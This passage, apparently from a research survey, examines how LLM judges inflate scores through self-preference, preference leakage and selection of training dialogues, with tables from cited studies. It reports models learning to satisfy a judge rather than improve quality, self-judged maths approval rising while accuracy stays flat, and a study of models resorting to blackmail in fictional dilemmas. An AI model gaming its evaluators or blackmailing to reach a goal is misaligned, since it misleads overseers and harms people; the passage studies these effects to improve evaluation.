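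A likely explanation is that judges prefer text they find predictable. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) judge one another's replies. On average, judges assigned about twice as much probability to each token in replies from their own family as to each token in replies from other families. When the researchers took this into account, the statistical effect of belonging to the same family shrank by 61%. SFT trains a student to write what its generator would have written, so the student's text should also become more predictable to the generator. Awuni and colleagues didn't test this, because none of their models was another's student.

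Predictability probably isn't the whole explanation. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) took the outputs that judges found most predictable and compared how judges treated their own with how they treated others'. A ratio of 1 would mean no self-preference, and the ratio was 1.48 for coding problems but only 1.03 for health questions. The study also found more self-preference when judges recognised an output as their own, so self-preference and preference leakage may work in partly different ways.

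Preference leakage was lowest for mathematical questions and higher for programming and writing, where more than one answer can be good. It was also lower when judges cited completeness as a reason than when they cited fairness. This is a problem for scores of consistency and collaborativeness. A judge rating how well a reply fits the flow of a conversation, or how engaging an assistant is, has no correct answer to compare against and can easily reward a familiar style instead of quality. Checking whether the clerk charged the right price is much less subjective.

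Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval test single replies, so none of these figures measures leakage in conversations. A transcript contains more of the student's writing, which could strengthen the effect, but it also shows the judge more of what the student did. The nearest evidence, from *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), concerns self-preference. Eleven models that handle images and text graded their own and one another's conversations. After correcting for each model's ability and each judge's leniency, all eleven favoured their own conversations, by an average of 2.6 points out of 100. The weakest model favoured itself most, by 12.9 points.

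### ConsistentChat under its two judges

Chen and colleagues published separate scores for ConsistentChat from Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct, which helped write the data, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which didn't. If Qwen favours models trained on its own text, ConsistentChat's lead over other datasets should be larger in Qwen's scores than in Llama's. The table shows its lead over the highest-scoring rival dataset in each case, with scores on a scale from 1 to 10.

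| Student and test | Lead under Qwen | Lead under Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, LIGHT | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, TOPDIAL | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LIGHT | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TOPDIAL | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Mistral-7B, LIGHT | 0.29 | −0.50 |
| Mistral-7B, TOPDIAL | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Average | 0.21 | 0.08 |

ConsistentChat's average lead is larger under Qwen than under Llama because of one result. For Mistral on LIGHT, Llama gave the ConsistentChat student 6.21 and the ShareGPT student 6.71. Without that row, the average lead is 0.19 under Llama and 0.20 under Qwen. With it, the averages look like preference leakage, and if Llama's scores were fair, almost two thirds of the lead under Qwen would be due to Qwen's bias.

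The lead also depends on which rival is used for comparison. Against ShareGPT alone, and again leaving out Mistral on LIGHT, it is 0.36 with Qwen as judge and 0.43 with Llama. There is no good reason to discard the Mistral result on LIGHT, which might reflect a real disagreement between the judges, but six comparisons are too few to tell. The table doesn't settle whether Qwen favoured models trained on its own text.

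Calculating a leakage score would require a second set of students trained on dialogues written by Llama, and Chen and colleagues had no reason to train one. Qwen probably wrote ConsistentChat's replies, but if another model did, the students would have inherited little of Qwen's style.

Leakage is less of a worry for TurnWise, because its student model barely improved on single requests under the same judge, and for CollabLLM, because its generator and judge came from different developers.

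### Is the bias real?

How strong self-preference appears depends heavily on how researchers measure it. A simple method is to check whether a judge prefers its own family's replies to everyone else's, but this ignores differences in the quality of the replies. By this method, Awuni and colleagues' Qwen judges seemed strongly biased, with a preference of 16.0 points, and the Yi judges seemed fair, at −0.4, but Qwen's replies were the best of the four families' and Yi's the worst. When the researchers kept the replies the same and compared the judges, as the leakage score also does, Qwen and Yi each favoured their own family by 7.6 points, Gemma by 8.4 and Llama by 3.4.

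Raw scores can also mislead because some judges are stricter than others. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) tested models on medical questions and found that every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other judges ranked them. One GPT model ranked its own answer above 93.7% of its competitors' answers. Yet it scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than other judges scored them, presumably because it scored all answers harshly.

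Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, make a more basic objection. Researchers often measure self-preference by counting how often a judge prefers its own wrong answers. But a model that couldn't answer a question will probably struggle to judge other answers to it too, and may pick a wrong one by chance. Roytburg and colleagues therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer and recorded how likely the judge was to choose it. They repeated earlier experiments with 16 models using this control. After they subtracted it, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained, and about half of the results lost statistical significance.

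The correction didn't remove the bias in every case. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a 62.0% chance of winning, and 19.3 points of that remained after the correction. For Llama-3.1-8B, the chance was 35.5%, and only 0.3 points remained. Roytburg and colleagues conclude that self-preference exists but that earlier studies often attributed it to the wrong models.

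Guessing can also distort the leakage score. Suppose judge A picks at random and gives each student 50% of the wins, while judge B correctly gives its own student 60% because that student is better. The leakage score is then about 10%, although neither judge is biased. In the AlpacaEval comparison of Mistral students, however, GPT-4o and Gemini each gave their own student well over half of the wins. They can't both be right about which student is better, and guessing doesn't explain why each favoured its own, because it only pulls a judge's results towards 50%.

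Another experiment suggests that self-preference depends on cues in the text. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), models judged selections instead of generated text, which removed most traces of style. Without labels showing who had made each selection, self-preference disappeared. Labelling selections as the judge's own raised their scores, and labelling them as another's lowered their scores, whether or not the labels were true. This is consistent with preference leakage, which works through style, but it also means that a judge should never be told which model wrote a reply.

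### A newer test with students of Claude

The closest recent test of leakage found no consistent effect. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, Granite-4.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, to coach dental hygiene students. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote all the training examples, each a single exchange. The researchers trained each model on 1,000, 2,000 and 3,800 examples, then had Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol score the replies on seven criteria.

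They reasoned that if Claude favours models that have learned from Claude's text, its scores should rise relative to GPT's as the amount of such text increases. They tested this with 14 comparisons, one for each combination of criterion and student. Claude's relative scores changed significantly in the expected direction in three comparisons and in the opposite direction in six, and no criterion showed the expected change in both students. For correctness, the amount by which Claude's scores exceeded GPT's grew from 0.059 to 0.168 (on a scale from 0 to 1) for the Qwen student, but shrank from 0.200 to 0.148 for the Granite student.

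The design could easily miss a real effect. Both students may have picked up Claude's style from the first 1,000 examples, in which case more examples would add little. The study had no comparison student trained on another generator's text. The judges also used Claude's reply as the reference for correctness and completeness, so a student that resembles Claude could score higher with either judge. DeShong and colleagues note that GPT-6.1 Sol was an unusual judge on several criteria, that they trained each version only once, and that no dental expert has graded the replies.

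*DistressBench* (2026), a test of crisis support, also found little sign of favouritism. Eleven of its 25 models came from the same developer as one of the three judges. When the researchers removed that judge and corrected for the smaller panel, they found that none of the eleven had gained materially from it. These models weren't known to have been trained on the judges' text, so the result only shows that sharing a developer with a judge doesn't always inflate a model's score.

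### Reducing the effect

Li and colleagues tried removing the features that judges respond to. A small Qwen model rewrote the students' replies without changing their meaning, and the judges compared the rewritten versions. Gemini 2.0 replaced Gemini 1.5, which was no longer available.

| What the rewriting removed | GPT and Gemini | Llama and Gemini | GPT and Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.5% | 18.8% | 2.3% |
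| Style | 9.0% | 14.6% | 3.3% |
| Format | 9.8% | 14.5% | 1.9% |
| Wording | 11.2% | 18.2% | 2.4% |

Removing style or format roughly halved the leakage between GPT and Gemini but reduced it by less than a quarter between Llama and Gemini. A lower score means that the judges agree more, but their verdicts may be no better.

For that reason, the researchers also compared judges with human verdicts. They collected pairs of replies in which one came from a student of GPT-4, such as the early chat models Vicuna and Alpaca, and had GPT-4 judge them. Their measure, error bias, is the difference between two error rates:

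error bias = (share of the other model's rightful wins that the judge gave to the student) − (share of the student's rightful wins that the judge gave to the other model)

A win is rightful if it matches people's preferences. A judge that errs often, but equally in both directions, has an error bias of zero.

| Method | Error bias (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8 |
| Telling the judge to be impartial | 18.3 |
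| Reasoning step by step before the verdict | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing | 18.7 |
| One correction for all verdicts | 20.7 |
| Separate corrections for different kinds of comparison | 7.3 |

Only the last method, contextual calibration, made a large difference. It estimates the judge's bias on a separate set of similar comparisons, then adjusts the judge's verdicts to compensate. Paraphrasing, which resembles the rewriting above, didn't help here. Calibrating a judge of consistency would require human ratings of conversations, and raters often disagree.

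Choosing an unrelated judge is simpler. Nahhas, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking*, trained models to rank children's stories by how well they reflect a culture. One judge supplied the training scores and another, from a different family, scored the final results. They did not use the second judge to train the models, choose settings or decide when to stop, since any of these could fit the models to its preferences. Nahhas and colleagues call the result "leakage-free", but using a judge from a different family can't guarantee that. A judge from another developer may have learned from the generator's text, or may just favour the same style.

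Using several judges gives some protection against this bias. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) used three judges from different developers, none from the generator's or the student's model family, and accepted a finding only if it held under each judge separately. It also withheld the generator's answers from the judges so that they wouldn't reward resemblance to them. Kamiński and colleagues similarly used a judge from outside the generator's family to repair their test conversations, under rules checked against human annotators.

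The order of the replies can also affect a judge's verdict. Awuni and colleagues' judges changed their verdict in 55.4% of cases when the two replies were swapped, so a comparison in only one order can be unreliable even with an unrelated judge.

Developers can also draw their training data from several generators. This should reduce leakage towards any one of them, because leakage rose with a single generator's share of the data. But it could also spread a smaller bias over more judges, leaving fewer models that count as unrelated.

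Mixed data may also help if the fine-tuned model will itself act as a judge. Schaffelder and Gatt had versions of Llama-3.1-8B compare summaries of news articles, some of which the original Llama had written. They measured how much more each version preferred Llama's summaries to the others, on a scale where 0 means no preference. The original model scored 0.258. Fine-tuning lowered the score to 0.193 with Llama's own replies, 0.159 with replies from four models and −0.013 with human replies. The experiment measured the judge's bias towards Llama, not the inflation of a student's score, but it suggests that human text reduces such bias much more than a mixture of synthetic text does.

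## Training dialogues selected by a judge's score

A judge can inflate a student's score if it also selected the student's training dialogues. Developers often generate several candidate dialogues for each scenario, have a judge model score them and fine-tune only on the ones with the highest scores. If the same judge then scores the student, it is rating conversations that resemble the ones it picked. Unlike preference leakage, this can happen even when the judge is unrelated to the model that generated the dialogues.

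Suppose a judge favors dialogues in which the clerk thanks the visitor for every question. An unrelated model writes four dialogues about group tickets. Two give the right price, and in one of those the clerk also thanks the visitor each time, so the judge picks that one. Over thousands of scenarios, the selected dialogues will contain more correct prices and more thanks than the rest, and SFT teaches the student both. The judge then scores the student higher for both, although only the correct prices help visitors.

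### How much selection can inflate a score

A simple model shows the size of the effect. Let the judge's score for a dialogue be:

score = quality + taste

Suppose a judge's score is the sum of quality, which an ideal rater would measure, and taste, which is whatever else this judge likes. Assume that the two are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. The score then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of four random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring of four dialogues scores about 1.46 above average. Quality and taste vary equally, so each accounts for half of that, or 0.73. If the student reproduces the selected dialogues faithfully, the judge that selected them will measure a gain of 1.46, while an unbiased judge will measure only 0.73.

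The table varies the number of candidates and the strength of the judge's taste.

| Dialogues kept | Standard deviation of taste | Gain seen by the selecting judge | Gain in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 2 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Best of 4 | 1 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| Best of 16 | 1 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| Best of 4 | 0.5 | 1.15 | 0.92 |
| Best of 4 | 2 | 2.30 | 0.46 |

The last two rows show why a large reported gain can be a bad sign. Selection by the judge with the strongest taste produces twice the reported gain of selection by the judge with the weakest, but only half the improvement in quality.

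Statisticians call this overestimate the winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a general formula for it. Apart from a term that is zero on fresh data, the measured gain of the best of K candidates exceeds the true gain by an average of (1 − h²) · σ · κ. Here h² is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences, σ is the standard deviation of the scores, and κ is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws. For the best of four dialogues above, this gives 0.5 × 1.41 × 1.03, or 0.73 again. When the error is random, scoring the winner a second time removes the overestimate. But a judge's preferences are stable, and the student has learned to satisfy them, so the overestimate will reappear when the judge scores new conversations.

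Stricter selection always improves quality in this model, but not in general. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an example with five possible outputs, one of which the scoring rule badly overrates. As the number of candidates grows, average quality rises from 0.31 to about 0.68, then falls towards 0.10 as the overrated output wins nearly every time. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that picking the best candidate becomes more prone to the winner's curse as the number of candidates grows.

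Selection can raise a judge's approval with almost no gain in quality. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a model write 16 answers to each coding problem and kept the one a judge rated highest. The judge's approval rose, but the share of answers that passed their tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

A student model can also learn flaws that the judge overlooks. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) planted known biases in answers to 50 questions, kept the highest-scoring biased answer to each, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on these answers. The model reproduced those biases when answering other questions.

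### SOTOPIA-π

*SOTOPIA-π* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024), an early experiment with conversations, compared human ratings with those of the judge that selected the training data. It builds on SOTOPIA, the test in which models play characters with private goals. GPT-4 invented the training tasks, such as persuading a friend to join a weekend trip, and played both characters in a set of expert dialogues. It then scored from 0 to 10 how well each character had achieved their goal in each dialogue. The researchers used these scores to select the training data, and GPT-4 also rated the finished models.

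Three copies of the chat version of Mistral-7B were fine-tuned. The first was trained on GPT-4's dialogues, after a fairly loose selection that kept at least the best two of ten for each character in every task. The second was trained on dialogues in which Mistral played both characters, with only the top fifth kept for each task. The third was trained on GPT-4's dialogues first and then on the best of its own.

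For the test, each model held 28 conversations with GPT-3.5 on 14 hard tasks. GPT-4 and human raters scored the same conversations, and the raters didn't know which model played which character. The table shows the average goal scores.

| Model | GPT-4's rating | People's rating | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, original | 3.25 | 2.89 | 0.36 |
| Trained on its own selected dialogues | 3.96 | 3.32 | 0.64 |
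| Trained on GPT-4's selected dialogues | 4.82 | 3.55 | 1.27 |
| Trained on GPT-4's, then on its own | 5.71 | 4.29 | 1.42 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.21 | 4.08 | 0.13 |
| GPT-4 | 5.89 | 5.25 | 0.64 |

GPT-4 rated the best student model almost as highly as itself (5.71 vs. 5.89), but human raters scored the student almost a full point below GPT-4 (4.29 vs. 5.25).

The students that learned from GPT-4's dialogues could have picked up its style as well as its preferences, so their scores may also include preference leakage. The effect of selection is clearest in the student trained only on its own dialogues, because GPT-4 wrote none of the replies it learned from. This student gained 0.71 in GPT-4's ratings and 0.43 in people's ratings, about 60% as much, whereas the simple model above would predict half.

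With only 28 conversations, that comparison is suggestive at best. GPT-4, but not people, rated a larger set of 140 conversations about the same tasks. It scored this student only 0.28 points above the original, less than the gain people saw in the smaller set. The best student, which had nearly tied with GPT-4 in the smaller set, scored 5.34 against GPT-4's 5.92.

The other ratings are better evidence for the effect of selection. GPT-4 selected dialogues by goal score alone, but it and the human raters also scored six other qualities, such as believability and respect for social rules. Averaged over all seven, the best student improved by 0.91 in the human ratings and 0.92 in GPT-4's, while the student trained on its own dialogues improved by 0.55 and 0.35. If GPT-4 were simply biased toward these students' style, it should have overrated them on the other qualities too. One reason it didn't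 may be that it had already given the original Mistral 8.25 out of 10 for believability, which left less room for improvement.

The average human rating over the seven qualities rose from 1.04 for the original Mistral to 1.95 for the best student, a clearly significant difference. The rise in the goal score narrowly missed the usual significance threshold (p = 0.059).

The best student also helped the other party more. Human raters scored how well GPT-3.5 met its own goals at 2.98 when it talked to the original Mistral, 3.64 with GPT-4 and 5.55 with the best student. Helping a partner meet its goals is close to what collaborativeness means for an assistant, although a negotiator who gives in too easily would produce the same pattern.

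The researchers trained no model on unselected dialogues, so it is unknown how much of this improvement came from selection. The original Mistral had trouble keeping a conversation going. In a side test about a planned assault, it participated properly in only two of nine conversations. Any set of complete dialogues might have taught it to keep talking, regardless of their scores.

### What later SOTOPIA work changed

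Later researchers mostly replaced selection with reinforcement learning and scored individual lines instead of whole conversations. In *Sotopia-RL*, Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on dialogues in which GPT-4o played both characters. GPT-4o then read each finished dialogue and scored how much each line had contributed to the speaker's goal, to the relationship and to what the speaker learned. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these scores from the conversation so far, then used it to train the fine-tuned Qwen model further.

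Four people, who didn't know which method had produced each conversation, compared the result with a version of Qwen trained by the SOTOPIA-π method.

| Training | GPT-4o's goal rating | People's goal rating |
|---|---|---|
| SOTOPIA-π method | 6.84 | 5.41 |
| Reinforcement learning, goal only | 7.21 | 5.80 |
| Reinforcement learning, all three scores | 7.81 | 5.89 |

The full method scored 0.97 higher than the SOTOPIA-π method when GPT-4o rated the conversations and 0.48 higher when people did. Adding the scores for relationship and knowledge accounted for 0.60 of the gain in GPT-4o's ratings but only 0.09 of the gain in people's. People rated only 28 conversations per method here too, so the 0.09 is especially uncertain.

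Yu and colleagues argue that the student learned more than how to score well with its judge, because it also improved with other judges and other conversation partners. The next table shows its lead over the fine-tuned model that reinforcement learning started from. GPT-4o judged all the partner tests.

| Model | Lead when this model is the judge | Lead when this model is the partner |
|---|---|---|
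| GPT-4o | 1.05 | 1.48 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.92 | 0.38 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.29 | 0.17 |

The lead was similar under all four judges, so a preference specific to GPT-4o can't explain it. But the judges may share a preference that people don't have, possibly for longer lines. The student's lines averaged 77 words, compared with 36 for the SOTOPIA-π method.

The partner mattered much more. The lead was largest with GPT-4o, which had played both sides of the training dialogues, and almost disappeared with Claude. The student also revealed its character's secrets more often than the model it started from. Keeping secrets was not one of the three qualities that training rewarded.

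More recent work has kept the judge's score as the goal. *One Model, All Roles* (2026) uses SFT only as a warm-up and then rewards the model with the combined score on SOTOPIA's seven criteria. *SAVOIR* (2026) uses a method from game theory to change how a conversation's score is divided among its lines. A fairer division can make training more efficient, but it doesn't correct a wrong score. Abdulhai and colleagues' consistency measures carry the same risk, since they were used both as the training reward and to report the results.

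### Training and testing with the same simulated user

A student can adapt to a simulated user as well as to a judge. Suppose the simulated visitor in the museum's training data always answers every question in full. The clerk might learn to open with five questions about group size, ages, date, language and access needs, because this visitor answers them all in one message. A real visitor might answer only the first question, or leave. If the test uses the same simulated visitor, the clerk will score well and the test won't reveal the problem.

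CollabLLM selected training replies that worked well with the same simulated user it used in its tests, so its study with 201 people was an important check on the test results.

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* shows that an assistant's score with the simulated user it trained with can be misleading. The assistant trained with an ordinary chat model as the user earned higher rewards with that model, but real people liked it no better than the untrained assistant. The researchers also tested each assistant with unfamiliar simulated users. Assistants trained with role-playing chat models did much worse with a simulator trained on real messages, while the assistant trained with such a simulator also did well with unfamiliar role-playing users. Testing with an unfamiliar simulated user can therefore be an inexpensive way to detect problems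 before a study with people.

In creative writing, role play and editing, the simulator based on real messages produced an assistant that met 10 to 13 percentage points more of the test's criteria than the one produced with the role-playing user. The two assistants did not differ significantly in maths and coding. The researchers suggest that success in maths and coding depends mainly on solving the problem, and much less on how the assistant deals with the user. If so, collaboration scores are especially prone to this kind of error.

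*MIMESIS* (2026) tested its agents with nine user models that were not used in the agents' training. Agents trained with the paper's own simulator had higher overall scores with all nine than agents trained with GPT-5.5. This consistency makes the improvement much harder to attribute to the habits of one partner.

New simulated users still can't replace people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated shoppers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Changing the model that played the user changed an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. Tests with simulated users underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. The simulated users were also poorer stand-ins for speakers of Indian English and African American English.

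Asking the simulated user to rate the conversation adds another bias. In Zhou and colleagues' customer-service comparison, simulated users gave uniformly more positive feedback than people did.

### Training on cases like the test

Test cases can also be too similar to the training data, and changing the judge or user won't reveal this. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested models on fictional dilemmas in which an AI can pursue its goal by unethical means, such as blackmail. They generated about 10,000 transcripts of similar dilemmas, used a judge model to keep only those in which the assistant behaved well, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them. Misbehaviour on the test fell only from 22% to 15%. Selecting transcripts by the score of a preference model, which predicts what people would prefer, worked even less well.

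Improving the replies helped more than selecting dialogues by score. When the researchers instructed the generator to reason about its values in the replies, and removed the instruction before training, misbehaviour fell to about 3%. But training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. A model trained on a much smaller set of conversations, in which users ask for advice about their own dilemmas, did as well on the test and better in an audit. Training on dilemmas like those in the test is like training a museum clerk on group-ticket dialogues and testing only on more of them, without checking whether the clerk also asks for missing details when someone wants to book a school workshop.

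### A sound test

To test whether selecting dialogues by a judge's score improves the museum's clerk, a developer could generate four dialogues for each of 5,000 scenarios. One copy of the model trains on the highest-scoring dialogue from each group of four, and a second copy trains on one picked at random. Everything else stays the same, including the number of dialogues and, as nearly as possible, their length. The difference between the two copies is the effect of selection. Comparing the first copy only with the original model would also include the effect of training on 5,000 dialogues, however they were chosen.

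Such control groups are rare, but the preliminary experiment for ConsistentChat had one. Training on the most consistent ShareGPT conversations instead of a random selection made little difference.

Both clerks should then talk to users neither has met. These should include people if possible, and otherwise several simulated users from different sources, at least one trained on real messages. Some scenarios should be of kinds the training data did not cover.

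The most reliable measure is whether the visitor got what she came for. A program can check whether the clerk charged the party of twelve €48, and the clerk's politeness doesn't affect the result. In one of Zhou's experiments, a model solved school maths problems without writing out its reasoning, judged its own answers and trained on those judgements. The judge's approval rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose slightly and the judge's approval did not become inflated.

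For qualities that a program can't check, the developer needs a judge unrelated to both the generator and the judge that selected the dialogues. This judge should play no part in training decisions, as in Nahhas and colleagues' study, because using its scores to pick the best of several versions is another form of selection.

An unrelated judge alone isn't enough, however. Judges from the Llama and Gemma families also accepted more of the wrong maths answers after training. Even when Qwen, Llama and Gemma all had to agree, they accepted 55% of the wrong answers, up from 44% before training. The judges responded to how plausible an answer looked, and training had made the wrong ones look more plausible.

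Having the judge commit to its own answer before considering the one it was judging helped far more, cutting the share of wrong answers it accepted from 72% to about 1%. A judge could likewise work out the group price before checking the clerk's. The method is harder to apply to tone or tact, which have no single right answer.

Human raters should therefore compare at least some of the conversations, in random order and without knowing which clerk is which. Having the selecting judge rate the same pairs gives a direct estimate of how much selection inflated the result. If the judge prefers the clerk trained on selected dialogues in 70% of comparisons and people prefer that clerk in 58%, the estimate is 12 percentage points.

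The human evaluation has to be fairly large. The developer needs about 300 independent comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 58% at the usual 5% significance level, and about 780 for a win rate of 55%.
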